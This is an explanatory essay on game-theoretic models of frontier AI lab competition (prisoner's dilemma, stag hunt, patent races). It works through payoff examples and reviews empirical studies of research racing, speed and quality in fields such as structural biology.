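# Is Frontier AI Development a Commons Problem, a Patent Race or an Assurance Game?

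## What are the three models, and what does each say a lab will do?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable AI systems of the day. A handful of companies, known as labs, do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each lab hopes to win customers, staff and investment by releasing a stronger system before its rivals. Much of the danger from these systems falls on people who have no say in how fast a lab works. Writers on AI policy have borrowed three models from economics and game theory to describe this situation. In a commons problem, each party gains from using a shared resource while most of the damage falls on others. In a patent race, parties spend on research and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect otherwise.

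The choice of model matters for predicting how a lab will use one more unit of computing power. The lab can use it to train a more capable system, or to test its systems and study how to make them safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for racing, describes this trade-off with a toy model by Joe Carlsmith. In that model, a lab's capability frontier is the level of capability it has reached so far, and its safety range is the level it could handle safely. The lab is safe only while its safety range stays above its capability frontier. Using the unit for capability raises the frontier, and using it for safety raises the range.

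In the textbook account, a lab that cares only about profit spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from this account and lists the returns on safety: customers who pay more for a product they trust, avoided lawsuits and fines, and an undamaged reputation. But some of the benefit of safety goes to outsiders. A car with bad brakes endangers its owner, who can buy another make next time, but it also endangers pedestrians, who aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone else an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing harmful ones. Rivals make the problem worse by raising the value of speed and by giving a lab reason to fear that they won't match its restraint. The commons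 model is based on the externality, the patent race on the value of speed, and the assurance game on the fear that restraint won't be matched.

### Two labs, two speeds

Two labs, A and B, each choose between Careful and Fast. Game theorists call the labs players. A player's payoff is a number for how much it values an outcome, all things considered. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither lab gains by changing its choice alone.

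Writers often use the prisoner's dilemma to stand for a commons. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is Fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is Careful, A gets 3 from Careful and 4 from Fast. If B is Fast, A gets 1 from Careful and 2 from Fast. Fast is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both labs to choose Fast. Each then gets 2, though both would get 3 if both chose Careful. A does not need to guess what B will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work.

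If both labs choose Careful, each gets 3. A lab that switches to Fast adds 1 to its own payoff and takes 2 from the other's, and every cell in the table follows from that rule. The lab counts its own gain but ignores the other lab's loss, which is an externality. If a court or a tax made it pay for that loss, Careful would become its best response whatever the other lab did.

The table leaves out people outside the labs. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a 2025 essay, uses the same four pairs of payoffs as rankings and adds a third ranking for humanity, whose best outcome (4) is both labs being Careful and whose worst (1) is both being Fast. Each lab would still prefer another outcome to both being Careful.

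Now change the payoffs a little.

| Assurance game | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is Fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is Careful, A now does best by being Careful too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B is Fast, A still does best by being Fast, getting 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both labs are Careful and one where both are Fast, and both labs prefer the first. This game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare gets nothing.

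A's best choice now depends on the probability *p* that it thinks B will be Careful. Careful gives A an average payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and Fast gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = ½, so with these payoffs a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to choose either option has no reason to prefer one. If being Careful alone gave a lab 0 instead of 1, it would need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would be Careful for Careful to be the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation puts Fast ahead by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so A's trust in B doesn't affect which choice is better.

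Askell and colleagues use this comparison to find five things that make cooperation more attractive. One is trust, which is *p*. The other four are changes to the payoffs: more value in mutual care, a smaller loss from being Careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a Careful rival, and a worse result when everyone goes Fast. If one lab in an assurance game can move first in plain view, both will probably choose Careful, because the first lab knows that the second will want to match it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the second lab would go Fast to get the 4.

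If a lab were sure that its rival had slowed down, it would speed ahead in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down too in an assurance game. The two games are easy to confuse because slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both tables. In July 2026, in a story headlined *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but it also fits an assurance game.

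### A commons is wider than the dilemma

Philosophers treat the two-lab dilemma as only one form of commons problem. Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous. In the usual story, farmers each put a cow on shared land until the land can feed none of the cows. For AI, the closest equivalent to the land is the safety of everyone exposed to the systems. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a lab's speed that falls on others, which the lab therefore ignores.

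With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on how payoffs change with the number that cooperate. Suppose five labs could run a joint system for reporting accidents. It works only if at least three take part, it costs each participant 1, and when it works it is worth 3 to every lab, including those that stay out. If nobody takes part, a lab that joins alone loses 1, so nobody taking part is an equilibrium. Exactly three labs taking part is also an equilibrium. Each participant nets 2 and would drop to 0 by leaving, while the two outsiders get 3 and would drop to 2 by joining. Defecting is therefore not always a lab's best choice, because a lab gains by joining when exactly two others take part.

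The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other forms a commons problem can take. If each contribution adds the same small benefit for everyone, but the contributor loses more than it gains, the many-player game keeps the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. If being careful is worthwhile only when most others are careful, the commons is a stag hunt with many hunters. If being careful is worthwhile only when few others are, it resembles chicken, the game in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Calling frontier AI a commons therefore identifies who bears the harm, but doesn't settle whether a lab would respond to its rivals' restraint with restraint of its own.

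The encyclopedia also uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between free riders, who benefit from what others contribute, and foul dealers, who get ahead by making others worse off. A lab that skimps on safety can be both, because it leaves others to deal with the shared danger and may also take customers from a more careful rival. The theory of races covers the second effect.

### The patent race as a choice of effort

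In the standard economic model of a patent race, the first inventor takes the patent and the market that comes with it, while the runner-up "quietly vanishes from the scene", as the law review article *Publish or Perish* puts it. The article objects that real losers have other options, such as publishing their findings to block a rival's patent. For AI labs, the equivalent of the patent is the first-mover prize, the extra reward for reaching a capability before anyone else.

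In this model a lab chooses how much to spend. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal Sequential Contests*, sets out the version that Loury and then Dasgupta and Stiglitz made classic around 1980. Each firm pays a sum at the start, and the sum fixes its hazard rate, meaning its chance of making the discovery in the next unit of time if it has not made it yet. When the hazard rate is proportional to spending, a firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of everyone's spending. If the firms are also patient, so that they do not mind when the prize arrives, the timing drops out and firm *i* expects

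V × *x*ᵢ / (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − *x*ᵢ

where V is the prize and *x*ᵢ is the firm's own spending. Economists had long studied this same formula as a model of lobbying, under the name of Gordon Tullock, and Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, proved the link between the two.

If the prize is 100, a firm keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected prize. The gain from an extra unit is 100 times the rivals' spending, divided by the square of total spending. For two equal firms, this gain falls to 1 when each spends 25. Each then wins half the time, for an expected prize of 50, and keeps 25 after costs. If both spent only 1, each would have the same even chance and keep 49. But each would then gain by spending more, because the best response to a rival who spends 1 is to spend 9, which wins nine times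 in ten.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives equilibrium spending for *n* equal firms as (*n* − 1)V/*n*² each, or (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize in total. With five firms and a prize of 100, each firm spends 16 and the total is 80. A firm stops at 16 because, when its rivals spend 64 in total, one more unit of spending would raise its expected winnings by 100 × 64 / 80² = 1, which only covers the unit's cost. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected winnings are 20 and its expected profit is 4. Moving from two firms to five lowers each firm's spending from 25 to 16 but raises the total from 50 to 80.

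The formula also shows how a lab responds when a rival slows down. If two labs each spend 25 and one cuts to 16, the other's best response is 24, so it eases off slightly and keeps a comfortable lead. A lab that is behind does the opposite. If its rival drops from 64 to 49, its own best spending rises from 16 to 21, because the race is worth contesting again. If one of five labs leaves, the other four each raise their spending from 16 to 18.75, which offsets most of the departing lab's cut, and the total falls only from 80 to 75.

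Firms spend more in total when they can see each other's spending. Hinnosaar finds that five firms which commit one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones have spent, use up about 96 of the 100, because the early movers spend more to discourage those who follow. In the assurance game, by contrast, seeing the other lab's choice let the two labs reach the better equilibrium. Even when firms can't see each other's spending, 25 is probably too low a forecast of what people spend. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which players spend more than the equilibrium amount.

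In the patent race model, the only harm is that firms waste money by duplicating each other's work. To explain why labs would neglect safety, one has to add the assumption that safety work slows a lab down, or at least speeds it up less than spending the same money elsewhere would. Askell and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. They also note that the pressure to cut safety is weaker if arriving first brings little advantage.

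### Where the models part

The commons column below describes the case in which the commons is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Commons problem | Patent race | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why a lab underinvests in safety** | Most of the harm from its speed falls on others | Effort spent on safety lowers its chance of arriving first | It expects rivals to go Fast and does not want to be Careful alone |
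| **How it reacts when a rival slows** | It stays Fast and enjoys the safer surroundings | It eases off a little if the two were level, and speeds up if it was behind or faces many other rivals | It slows too, if it believes the rival will stay slow |
| **What would change its choice** | Having to pay for the harm, or a common rule that binds every lab | A smaller prize for being first, or one that the runners-up share | Evidence that rivals are Careful, or a smaller loss from being Careful alone |

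More than one of the three models can describe the same lab at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A lab might well refuse to delay its next system for anyone but willingly adopt a testing standard that its rivals had adopted. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race, since countries can gain more by cooperating. That may be right about trade or shared research but wrong about military uses.

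The game can also change with how far ahead a lab looks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more in every round whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones (2 against 1), so a single round poses no dilemma. But risk builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the chance of disaster over the whole race is above about 13 percent, both would do better by always being safe, though the unsafe choice still earns more in each round.

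Repetition can turn a dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, because a lab that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate tomorrow. According to *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the same change happens in fisheries, where overfishing is profitable at first but then shrinks the stock, and with it the reward for cheating. The essay gives three reasons to doubt that AI will follow: capability does not run out with use, a rival's lead is hard to see, and the race may have only one round that counts. But it also argues that the dilemma begins to turn into a stag hunt if a lab that races is likely to lose control of what it builds, because the prize for racing is then worth much less than it looks.

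Which game the labs are playing therefore depends partly on the level of danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma while the risk of catastrophe is low and a stag hunt once the risk is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. They compare racing (developing as fast as possible) with pacing (holding development to a speed that safety work can match). At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at middling risk both are, and at high risk only pacing is. The same two labs could pass through all three conditions as their systems grow more dangerous, even if their goals stay the same.

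## Why do patent races produce too much research too soon?

When several firms chase the same discovery, one of them will probably make it earlier than a single firm would have. People then get to use the invention sooner, but economists who modelled patent races around 1980 found that firms can spend more on hurrying than the earlier date is worth. They argued that this happens because each firm ignores the loss it causes its rivals.

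In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumes that each firm makes a single payment at the start, which determines its hazard rate. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.36 a year takes an average of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, years to make the discovery. If two such firms work independently, their combined hazard rate is 0.72, so the first discovery comes after about 1.4 years on average, and each firm is equally likely to make it.

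Loury found that when the number of firms is fixed, each spends more on research than would be best for the firms as a group. He also found that when anyone can enter, too many firms do, at least where small laboratories become more efficient as they grow.

Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model so that firms pay a fixed sum to start and then a running cost until one of them makes the discovery. Both kinds of excess remain, but each firm now spends at a higher rate when more rivals join, whereas each of Loury's firms spends less.

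Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, were more guarded. They found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society, and that firms in a market may do research too fast and take too few risks. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a thesis that reviews all three models, attributes this caution partly to their assumption that each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total effort. Under that assumption, with free entry, each firm works at the efficient rate, but there can be too many or too few firms.

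### A race worked out in numbers

Take two firms, A and B, that pay running costs as in Lee and Wilde's model. The prize is 1 and the interest rate is 0.1 a year. A firm that wants a hazard of *h* must spend *h*² a year, so doubling its speed costs four times as much. The value to A of being in the race is

(*h*ᴬ − *h*ᴬ²) / (0.1 + *h*ᴬ + *h*ᴮ)

The numerator is A's expected yearly income, which is its yearly chance of winning times the prize of 1, minus its yearly spending. An investor values a permanent income by dividing it by the interest rate. This income stops as soon as either firm succeeds, so the denominator is the interest rate plus the two firms' hazards.

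Now suppose A considers a slightly higher hazard. A discovery brings A the prize of 1, but it also ends the race, so A gives up the value it had as a contestant. Call that value *V*ᴬ. The net gain from a discovery is 1 − *V*ᴬ, and the cost of a little more hazard is 2*h* per unit. A therefore speeds up until

2*h* = 1 − *V*ᴬ

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, derive the same condition for any cost that rises more and more steeply with speed.

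A's discovery also ends the race for B, whose value drops from *V*ᴮ to nothing. A has no reason to count this loss. A planner who ran both firms for their joint profit would count it, and would stop at

2*h* = 1 − *V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ

The racing firms overinvest only because their condition omits *V*ᴮ. Substituting the formula for value into each condition gives 3*h*² − 0.8*h* − 0.1 = 0 for the firms and 2*h*² + 0.2*h* − 0.1 = 0 for the planner.

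| | Racing | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard of each firm, per year** | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| **Average time to discovery** | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| **Spending by each firm, per year** | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| **Present value of the prize** | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| **Present value of both firms' spending** | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| **Combined value of the two firms** | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Racing firms spend four times as much per year and finish in half the time. Finishing earlier raises the present value of the prize by 0.10 but adds 0.18 to research costs, so the two firms together are worse off.

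An agreement to go at the planner's speed would not hold without enforcement. If both firms keep to a speed of 0.18, each is worth 0.32. If only A raises its speed to 0.36, A's value also rises to 0.36 and B's falls to 0.23. If both raise their speed to 0.36, each is worth 0.28. With only those two speeds to choose from, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Each firm also speeds up when its rival does. A firm with no rival would choose a hazard of 0.23. Against a rival at 0.18 it would choose 0.32, and against one at 0.36 it would choose 0.36. A faster rival makes staying in the race less valuable, so a firm has more to gain from winning.

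With five firms instead of two, each chooses a hazard of 0.45 and spends 0.20 a year. The race lasts only about five months on average, so each firm's expected total spending, before discounting, falls from 0.18 to 0.09 despite the higher yearly rate. This helps to reconcile Lee and Wilde's result with Loury's, because Lee and Wilde treat spending as a yearly rate, while Loury treats it as a one-off payment. The five firms are together worth 0.53, compared with 0.75 under joint planning, so the loss from racing grows from 0.08 to 0.22.

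### Close races and lopsided ones

A firm in this example that has worked for a year without success is no closer to discovery than one that has just started. Vickers remarks that such models are not really models of races, because in a race past effort matters. Letting firms change their spending over time does not make past effort matter. Reinganum's 1982 model does this, and spending rises. Vickers shows that it rises because the model discounts the costs but not the prize and has a fixed end date. Without those two assumptions, firms spend at a constant rate, the same one as in Lee and Wilde's model.

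One firm can lead another only if firms keep the progress they make. Grossman and Shapiro split the project into two equally hard stages, which can be thought of as research and development, and let each firm see which stage the other has reached. With the example's prize, interest rate and costs, their equations give the following speeds.

| State of the race | Hazard, per year | Spending, per year |
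|---|---|---|
| **Both firms in stage one** | 0.17 each | 0.029 each |
| **One firm ahead** | Leader 0.26, follower 0.12 | Leader 0.070, follower 0.015 |
| **Both firms in stage two** | 0.36 each | 0.129 each |

The firm that pulls ahead speeds up because it is closer to the prize, and the other slows down. If the follower then catches up, its spending rises almost ninefold and the leader's nearly doubles. The leader spends more because the value of its position has dropped from 0.47 to 0.28, so it has more to gain by winning. The follower spends more because it is now working for the prize itself rather than just a place in the final stage.

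Grossman and Shapiro prove that a leader always works harder than a follower, and that both work harder still when they are level in the second stage. How the firms respond when one first pulls ahead depends on the model's parameters. In most of the simulations with an active follower, the leader sped up. The follower never did, although Grossman and Shapiro construct a case in which it would. A follower is most likely to quit if the fixed costs of staying in are large, the prize is small or the interest rate is high.

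A follower may quit even when it is barely behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with two firms whose chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with experience. Both work at the same fixed intensity, and the prize is too small to repay two firms that race to the end. Suppose A starts slightly earlier than B. If both carried on, A would be the first to have enough experience to make staying in worthwhile even if B refused to quit. B would then have to give up and lose what it had spent. B can work this out in advance, so it never starts.

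Economists call this preemption. B stays out because it has no way to get ahead of A, even though its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as A's.

The possibility of leapfrogging, in which a follower becomes the new leader, keeps firms competing. Leapfrogging can happen by luck. In a two-stage project, the less experienced firm may finish the first stage sooner, and the more experienced firm may then be the one that drops out.

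Secrecy can also lead firms to do too much research too soon. Suppose the prize is 10, and in each period a firm can take one step for 0.8 or sprint, taking two steps for 2. Firms move at the same time and see each other's moves only afterwards. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. A needs one more step, and B needs two. If B expected A to take one step, B would sprint and tie. If B expected A to sprint, B would give up, and A would have wasted money on the extra step. In equilibrium, both firms therefore choose at random, with A sprinting 60 percent of the time and B sprinting 24 percent of the time and otherwise giving up.

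If the two firms were level in this example, both would research as fast as they could. If B needed three steps, it would drop out at once and A would take the cheap step. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the sooner firms learn of each other's moves, the smaller the gap at which a follower drops out. When they learn almost immediately, even the slightest lead ends the contest.

Christopher Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for a race without luck, in which firms take turns to move and can choose how far to go. Usually one firm behaves as though it had no rival. That firm need not be the one nearest the finish, because a firm that values the prize more, is more patient or does research more cheaply can also deter its rival. Their 1987 paper added luck. Vickers's thesis contains a version like a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Both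 firms work hard when they are close together. Once one has a lead, both slow down markedly without stopping, and the leader very probably wins.

These models predict that a close race will be fast and expensive, especially near the finish. When one firm is well ahead, the follower should cut back or leave, and the leader should work less hard than it would against an equal. Most of the waste therefore occurs while the outcome is in doubt. These predictions assume that firms know roughly where they stand. *Preemption Games with Private Information* points out that firms keep their technical progress secret, and finds that stronger patent rights do not necessarily make them disclose more. A firm that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to give up, so secrecy can prolong the race.

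### Undiscovered inventions as a common pool

Another line of work treats inventions as a shared resource. *Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) asks when a firm should develop an invention, rather than how much it should spend. *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (Kitch, 1977) summarises Barzel's answer by comparing technological information with fisheries, public roads, and pools of oil and water. Nobody has exclusive control of these resources, so people use them up too quickly if the first to arrive can keep what they take.

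Suppose an invention costs 100 to develop at any date and the interest rate is 10 percent. The invention would yield benefits of 5 a year if it existed now, and that figure grows by 5 percent a year as the market expands. An owner with no rivals would wait about 14 years, until the benefits reached 10 a year. Until then, each year's delay saves 10 in interest on the development cost and gives up less than 10 in benefits.

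A firm with rivals cannot wait that long. Each firm wants to move just before the others do, which pushes the date earlier until the winner makes no profit. In this example that date is today, because a stream that starts at 5 and grows by 5 percent a year has a present value of 100 at an interest rate of 10 percent, which equals the cost of the invention. If the firms could have waited, the invention would have earned a profit worth 25 in today's money.

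A patent race is a commons problem among the racers. Each firm's effort reduces the other's chance of a prize that only one can win, just as each boat's catch in a fishery leaves less for the other boats. The planner's *V*ᴮ, which A leaves out, corresponds to the fish that the other boats will not catch. The harm in a patent race is lost profit, and only the racing firms bear it.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) extends the idea from one invention to many. Researchers crowd into the most rewarding problems and ignore how their arrival lowers the chances of those already working on them. As a result, they tackle good problems too soon. This can waste so much that the total value of research is no higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. Drivers similarly fill a fast road until it is no quicker than the slow one.

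Barzel's remedy was to grant or auction exclusive rights to develop a technology, so that the owner could choose the right time to develop it. In the example with A and B, the benefit depends on whether the owner can run both laboratories. An owner who can run both gets the planner's value of 0.64. An owner with only one gets 0.54, slightly less than the 0.56 the two firms get by racing. A second laboratory helps because costs rise steeply with speed and because the two teams succeed or fail independently. If both teams were trying the same approach, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the second would add less.

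An exclusive right can also shift competition to an earlier stage. Grossman and Shapiro consider a patent for whoever finishes the first stage, which would force the other firm out. In many of their simulations, this raises the firms' combined value from that point on because it avoids the costly final contest. But winning the first stage is now worth more, so the firms may compete harder for it. With the numbers used here, each firm's hazard in the first stage rises from 0.17 to 0.20, which uses up about three-quarters of the gain. For some other values, the firms are worse off at the start of the race with the patent than without it.

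If the leader licenses its first-stage result to the follower, the follower no longer has to repeat the work, but the two firms then enter the most intense part of the race. In the example, licensing still raises their combined value from 0.51 to 0.56, so they can agree on a fee that leaves both better off. Grossman and Shapiro find that licensing is less attractive when the prize is large, because the final contest then uses up more of it.

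### When private research is too low

The main objection to this argument is that the winner's prize is usually smaller than the value of the discovery. Users may gain far more from a drug or a piece of software than they pay for it. Other firms also learn from the discovery and build on it, which economists call a knowledge spillover. A firm that cannot collect these gains has too little reason to do the research. If it expects to copy a rival's result cheaply, it may even prefer to wait and let the rival pay for the research.

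Grossman and Shapiro say that competing firms spend too much from society's point of view if the winner's prize equals the social benefit. Gains to consumers make the social benefit larger than the prize, while lost profits at firms outside the race make it smaller.

In the example, suppose the discovery is worth *S* to society, while the winner still receives 1. The best hazard for society then satisfies 2*h* + 20*h*² = *S*. The racing firms' hazard of 0.36 is best for society when *S* is about 3.3. The race is too fast if the discovery is worth less than that and too slow if it is worth more. This threshold depends heavily on the interest rate, and falls to about 1.8 at a rate of 30 percent.

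The overinvestment result therefore describes only one of several forces. Rivalry makes firms do more research than they would if they decided together, but whether they do too much for society as a whole depends on how much of the benefit goes to others. Theory cannot determine the size of these spillovers, so economists have tried to measure them. Even where there is too little research overall, firms may crowd into the wrong projects, as researchers do in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. A subsidy for all research would increase the total without drawing anyone away from the crowded projects.

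The objection concerns benefits that the prize leaves out. The prize can also leave out harms, but in the classic models a firm that doubles its speed endangers nobody. In the two-firm example, B can lose at most its chance of the prize, worth 0.28, and people outside the race lose nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh say their work differs from the older literature mainly because research in that literature does not create a common risk of disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeps the contest for a prize and adds a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. A lab in that position ignores both the risk of catastrophe it imposes on others and the harm its speed does to its rivals in the contest.

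## What have field studies and experiments found about racing?

According to patent-race theory, competing firms spend too much on research and finish sooner than they would without rivals. If careful work takes time, they should also do worse work. These claims are hard to test in frontier AI because there are only a handful of labs and all of them have rivals. Economists have instead studied drug companies, disk-drive makers and biologists, and experimenters have paid volunteers to compete in simple games.

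### Do races cause overinvestment?

A company's research benefits other companies through knowledge spillovers, but it also takes away their customers, which economists call business stealing. If business stealing were the larger effect, companies as a group would be spending too much on research.

The two effects are hard to tell apart because they often come from the same rival. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated them by measuring how closely American firms overlapped in the fields where they patented and in the industries where they sold. A camera maker and a maker of medical scanners, for example, may patent similar sensors without competing for customers. Research by firms that patent in the same fields should therefore mostly give a firm ideas, while research by firms that sell in the same industries should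 mostly reduce its sales.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the effects of research using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter the research budgets of a firm's neighbours for reasons that have little to do with the firm. The benefits from the spread of ideas far outweighed the losses from business stealing. They estimated that the return on research is at least twice as high for society as for the firm that pays for it.

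Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis on 1,985 firms with data up to 2015. They estimated the return on extra research at 57.7 percent for society and 13.6 percent for the firm. They also found evidence of business stealing, since a firm's value fell and it patented less when its market rivals did more research. A 10 percent rise in rivals' research went with a 5.4 percent rise in the firm's own research relative to its sales. That fits Lee and Wilde's model, in which firms speed up when rivals do, but firms in the same market may just be noticing the same opportunities.

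Drug discovery is a more direct test, since the first company to patent a drug can take much of the market. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal data on individual research programmes at 10 large pharmaceutical companies. Once they allowed for scientific advances that made a field attractive to everyone, one company's spending was only weakly related to another's. This counts against strong racing but doesn't rule it out. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage model, a firm spends more when a rival draws level and usually less when a rival pulls ahead, and the two responses could cancel out in an average.

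*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) did find signs of racing among disk-drive makers. Firms that trailed the technological leader innovated more, even after controls for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use. Rivalry should matter less in those cases, so the weaker pattern supports the view that rivalry was the cause. Grossman and Shapiro's model predicts the opposite, that the leader works harder. The disk-drive result better fits another of Reinganum's models, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product because it partly replaces the one the leader already sells.

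None of this suggests that AI labs do too much research in the ordinary economic sense, and the spillover estimates suggest that, if anything, companies do too little. But those estimates average over nearly 2,000 firms, whether or not they were competing for one large prize. They also measure only gains and losses to companies, leaving out accidents and other harm to the public, so a technology could have a high social return on this measure and still be advancing too fast.

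### Do races raise speed?

The best evidence on speed comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when each team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure. Most projects have one right answer, and rival teams rarely know about each other until one publishes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from the archive, each the first deposited for its protein.

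They could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they used what scientists already knew about a protein, such as its type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They call this prediction the project's potential. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

About 6 percent of low-potential projects ended in a race in which two teams finished at nearly the same time. The share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Teams typically took 1.8 years to complete low-potential projects and about two and a half months less to complete high-potential ones.

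Other differences between the proteins could explain this, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists with little reason to race. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of those structures. These groups spent more time on high-potential proteins than on others, while ordinary labs spent less. Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition shortens work on a high-potential protein by more than four months, or about 20 percent.

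Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked some structural biologists to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that a rival was unlikely. The 309 who replied expected the project to take 11 months on average when a rival was almost certain and 17 months when one was unlikely. Hill and Stein then put the same questions to scientists in other fields, and competition shortened the expected time in every field. Only about 8 percent of the scientists they contacted in this larger survey replied, and people may not act as they say they would.

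Two results complicate the claim that racing speeds up research. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same researcher, the difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Structural-genomics groups, which had the least reason to race, were also the fastest overall. They took an average of 0.6 years from collecting data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other labs. They worked on simpler proteins with larger teams, and they rarely waited to write a paper before depositing. Racing may therefore speed up a given team, but a team without rivals can still be fast if it has another reason to release its work quickly. For example, an AI lab with no rivals might still hurry to earn revenue.

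#### What scientists lose by coming second

Scientists are "scooped" when another team publishes the same discovery first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein measured how much being scooped hurts a team, using 1,611 races in which the second team had deposited its structure in the archive before the first team's became public. Both teams had finished the work by then, so the later difference between them mostly reflects the reward for being first.

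The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44 percent of their combined citations. It was almost as likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scientists on the losing team also received 20 percent fewer citations to their future work, and novices among them received 34 percent fewer.

The patent-race assumption that the loser gets nothing is far from true in structural biology, though scientists believe something closer to it. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a scooped paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations. The respondents also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, while data from the archive suggest 3 percent.

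In the contest model, effort depends on the gap between the first and second prizes. If two papers share 100 citations, the measured penalty gives the winner a lead of about 12 citations, while the penalty scientists expect would give it a lead of about 42. Scientists who acted on their beliefs would therefore put about three and a half times as much effort into winning as they would if they knew the true gap. Labs could also overestimate the first-mover prize, and how hard they race depends on what they think it is worth.

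Teams seem to hurry less once they have lost the race. Those scooped before depositing their work took 1.4 years longer to finish than those scooped afterwards, and they used the extra time to add more structures and write more about what the protein does.

### Do races lower quality?

The Protein Data Bank also records how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can compare the quality of thousands of projects on the same scale. Hill and Stein found that high-potential structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than low-potential ones. A drop of that size would take an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter. The gap narrowed by only about a tenth when they controlled for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, and it remained large when they compared projects led by the same researcher.

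Comparison with the structural-genomics groups again helps separate competition from other causes. These groups' high-potential structures were also worse than their low-potential ones, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein attribute the additional 0.4 standard deviations found in ordinary labs to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

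As a further check, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, but they are no more complex. Teams finished their structures about two months sooner, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is good evidence only if competition alone explains the difference in quality, which nobody can show for certain.

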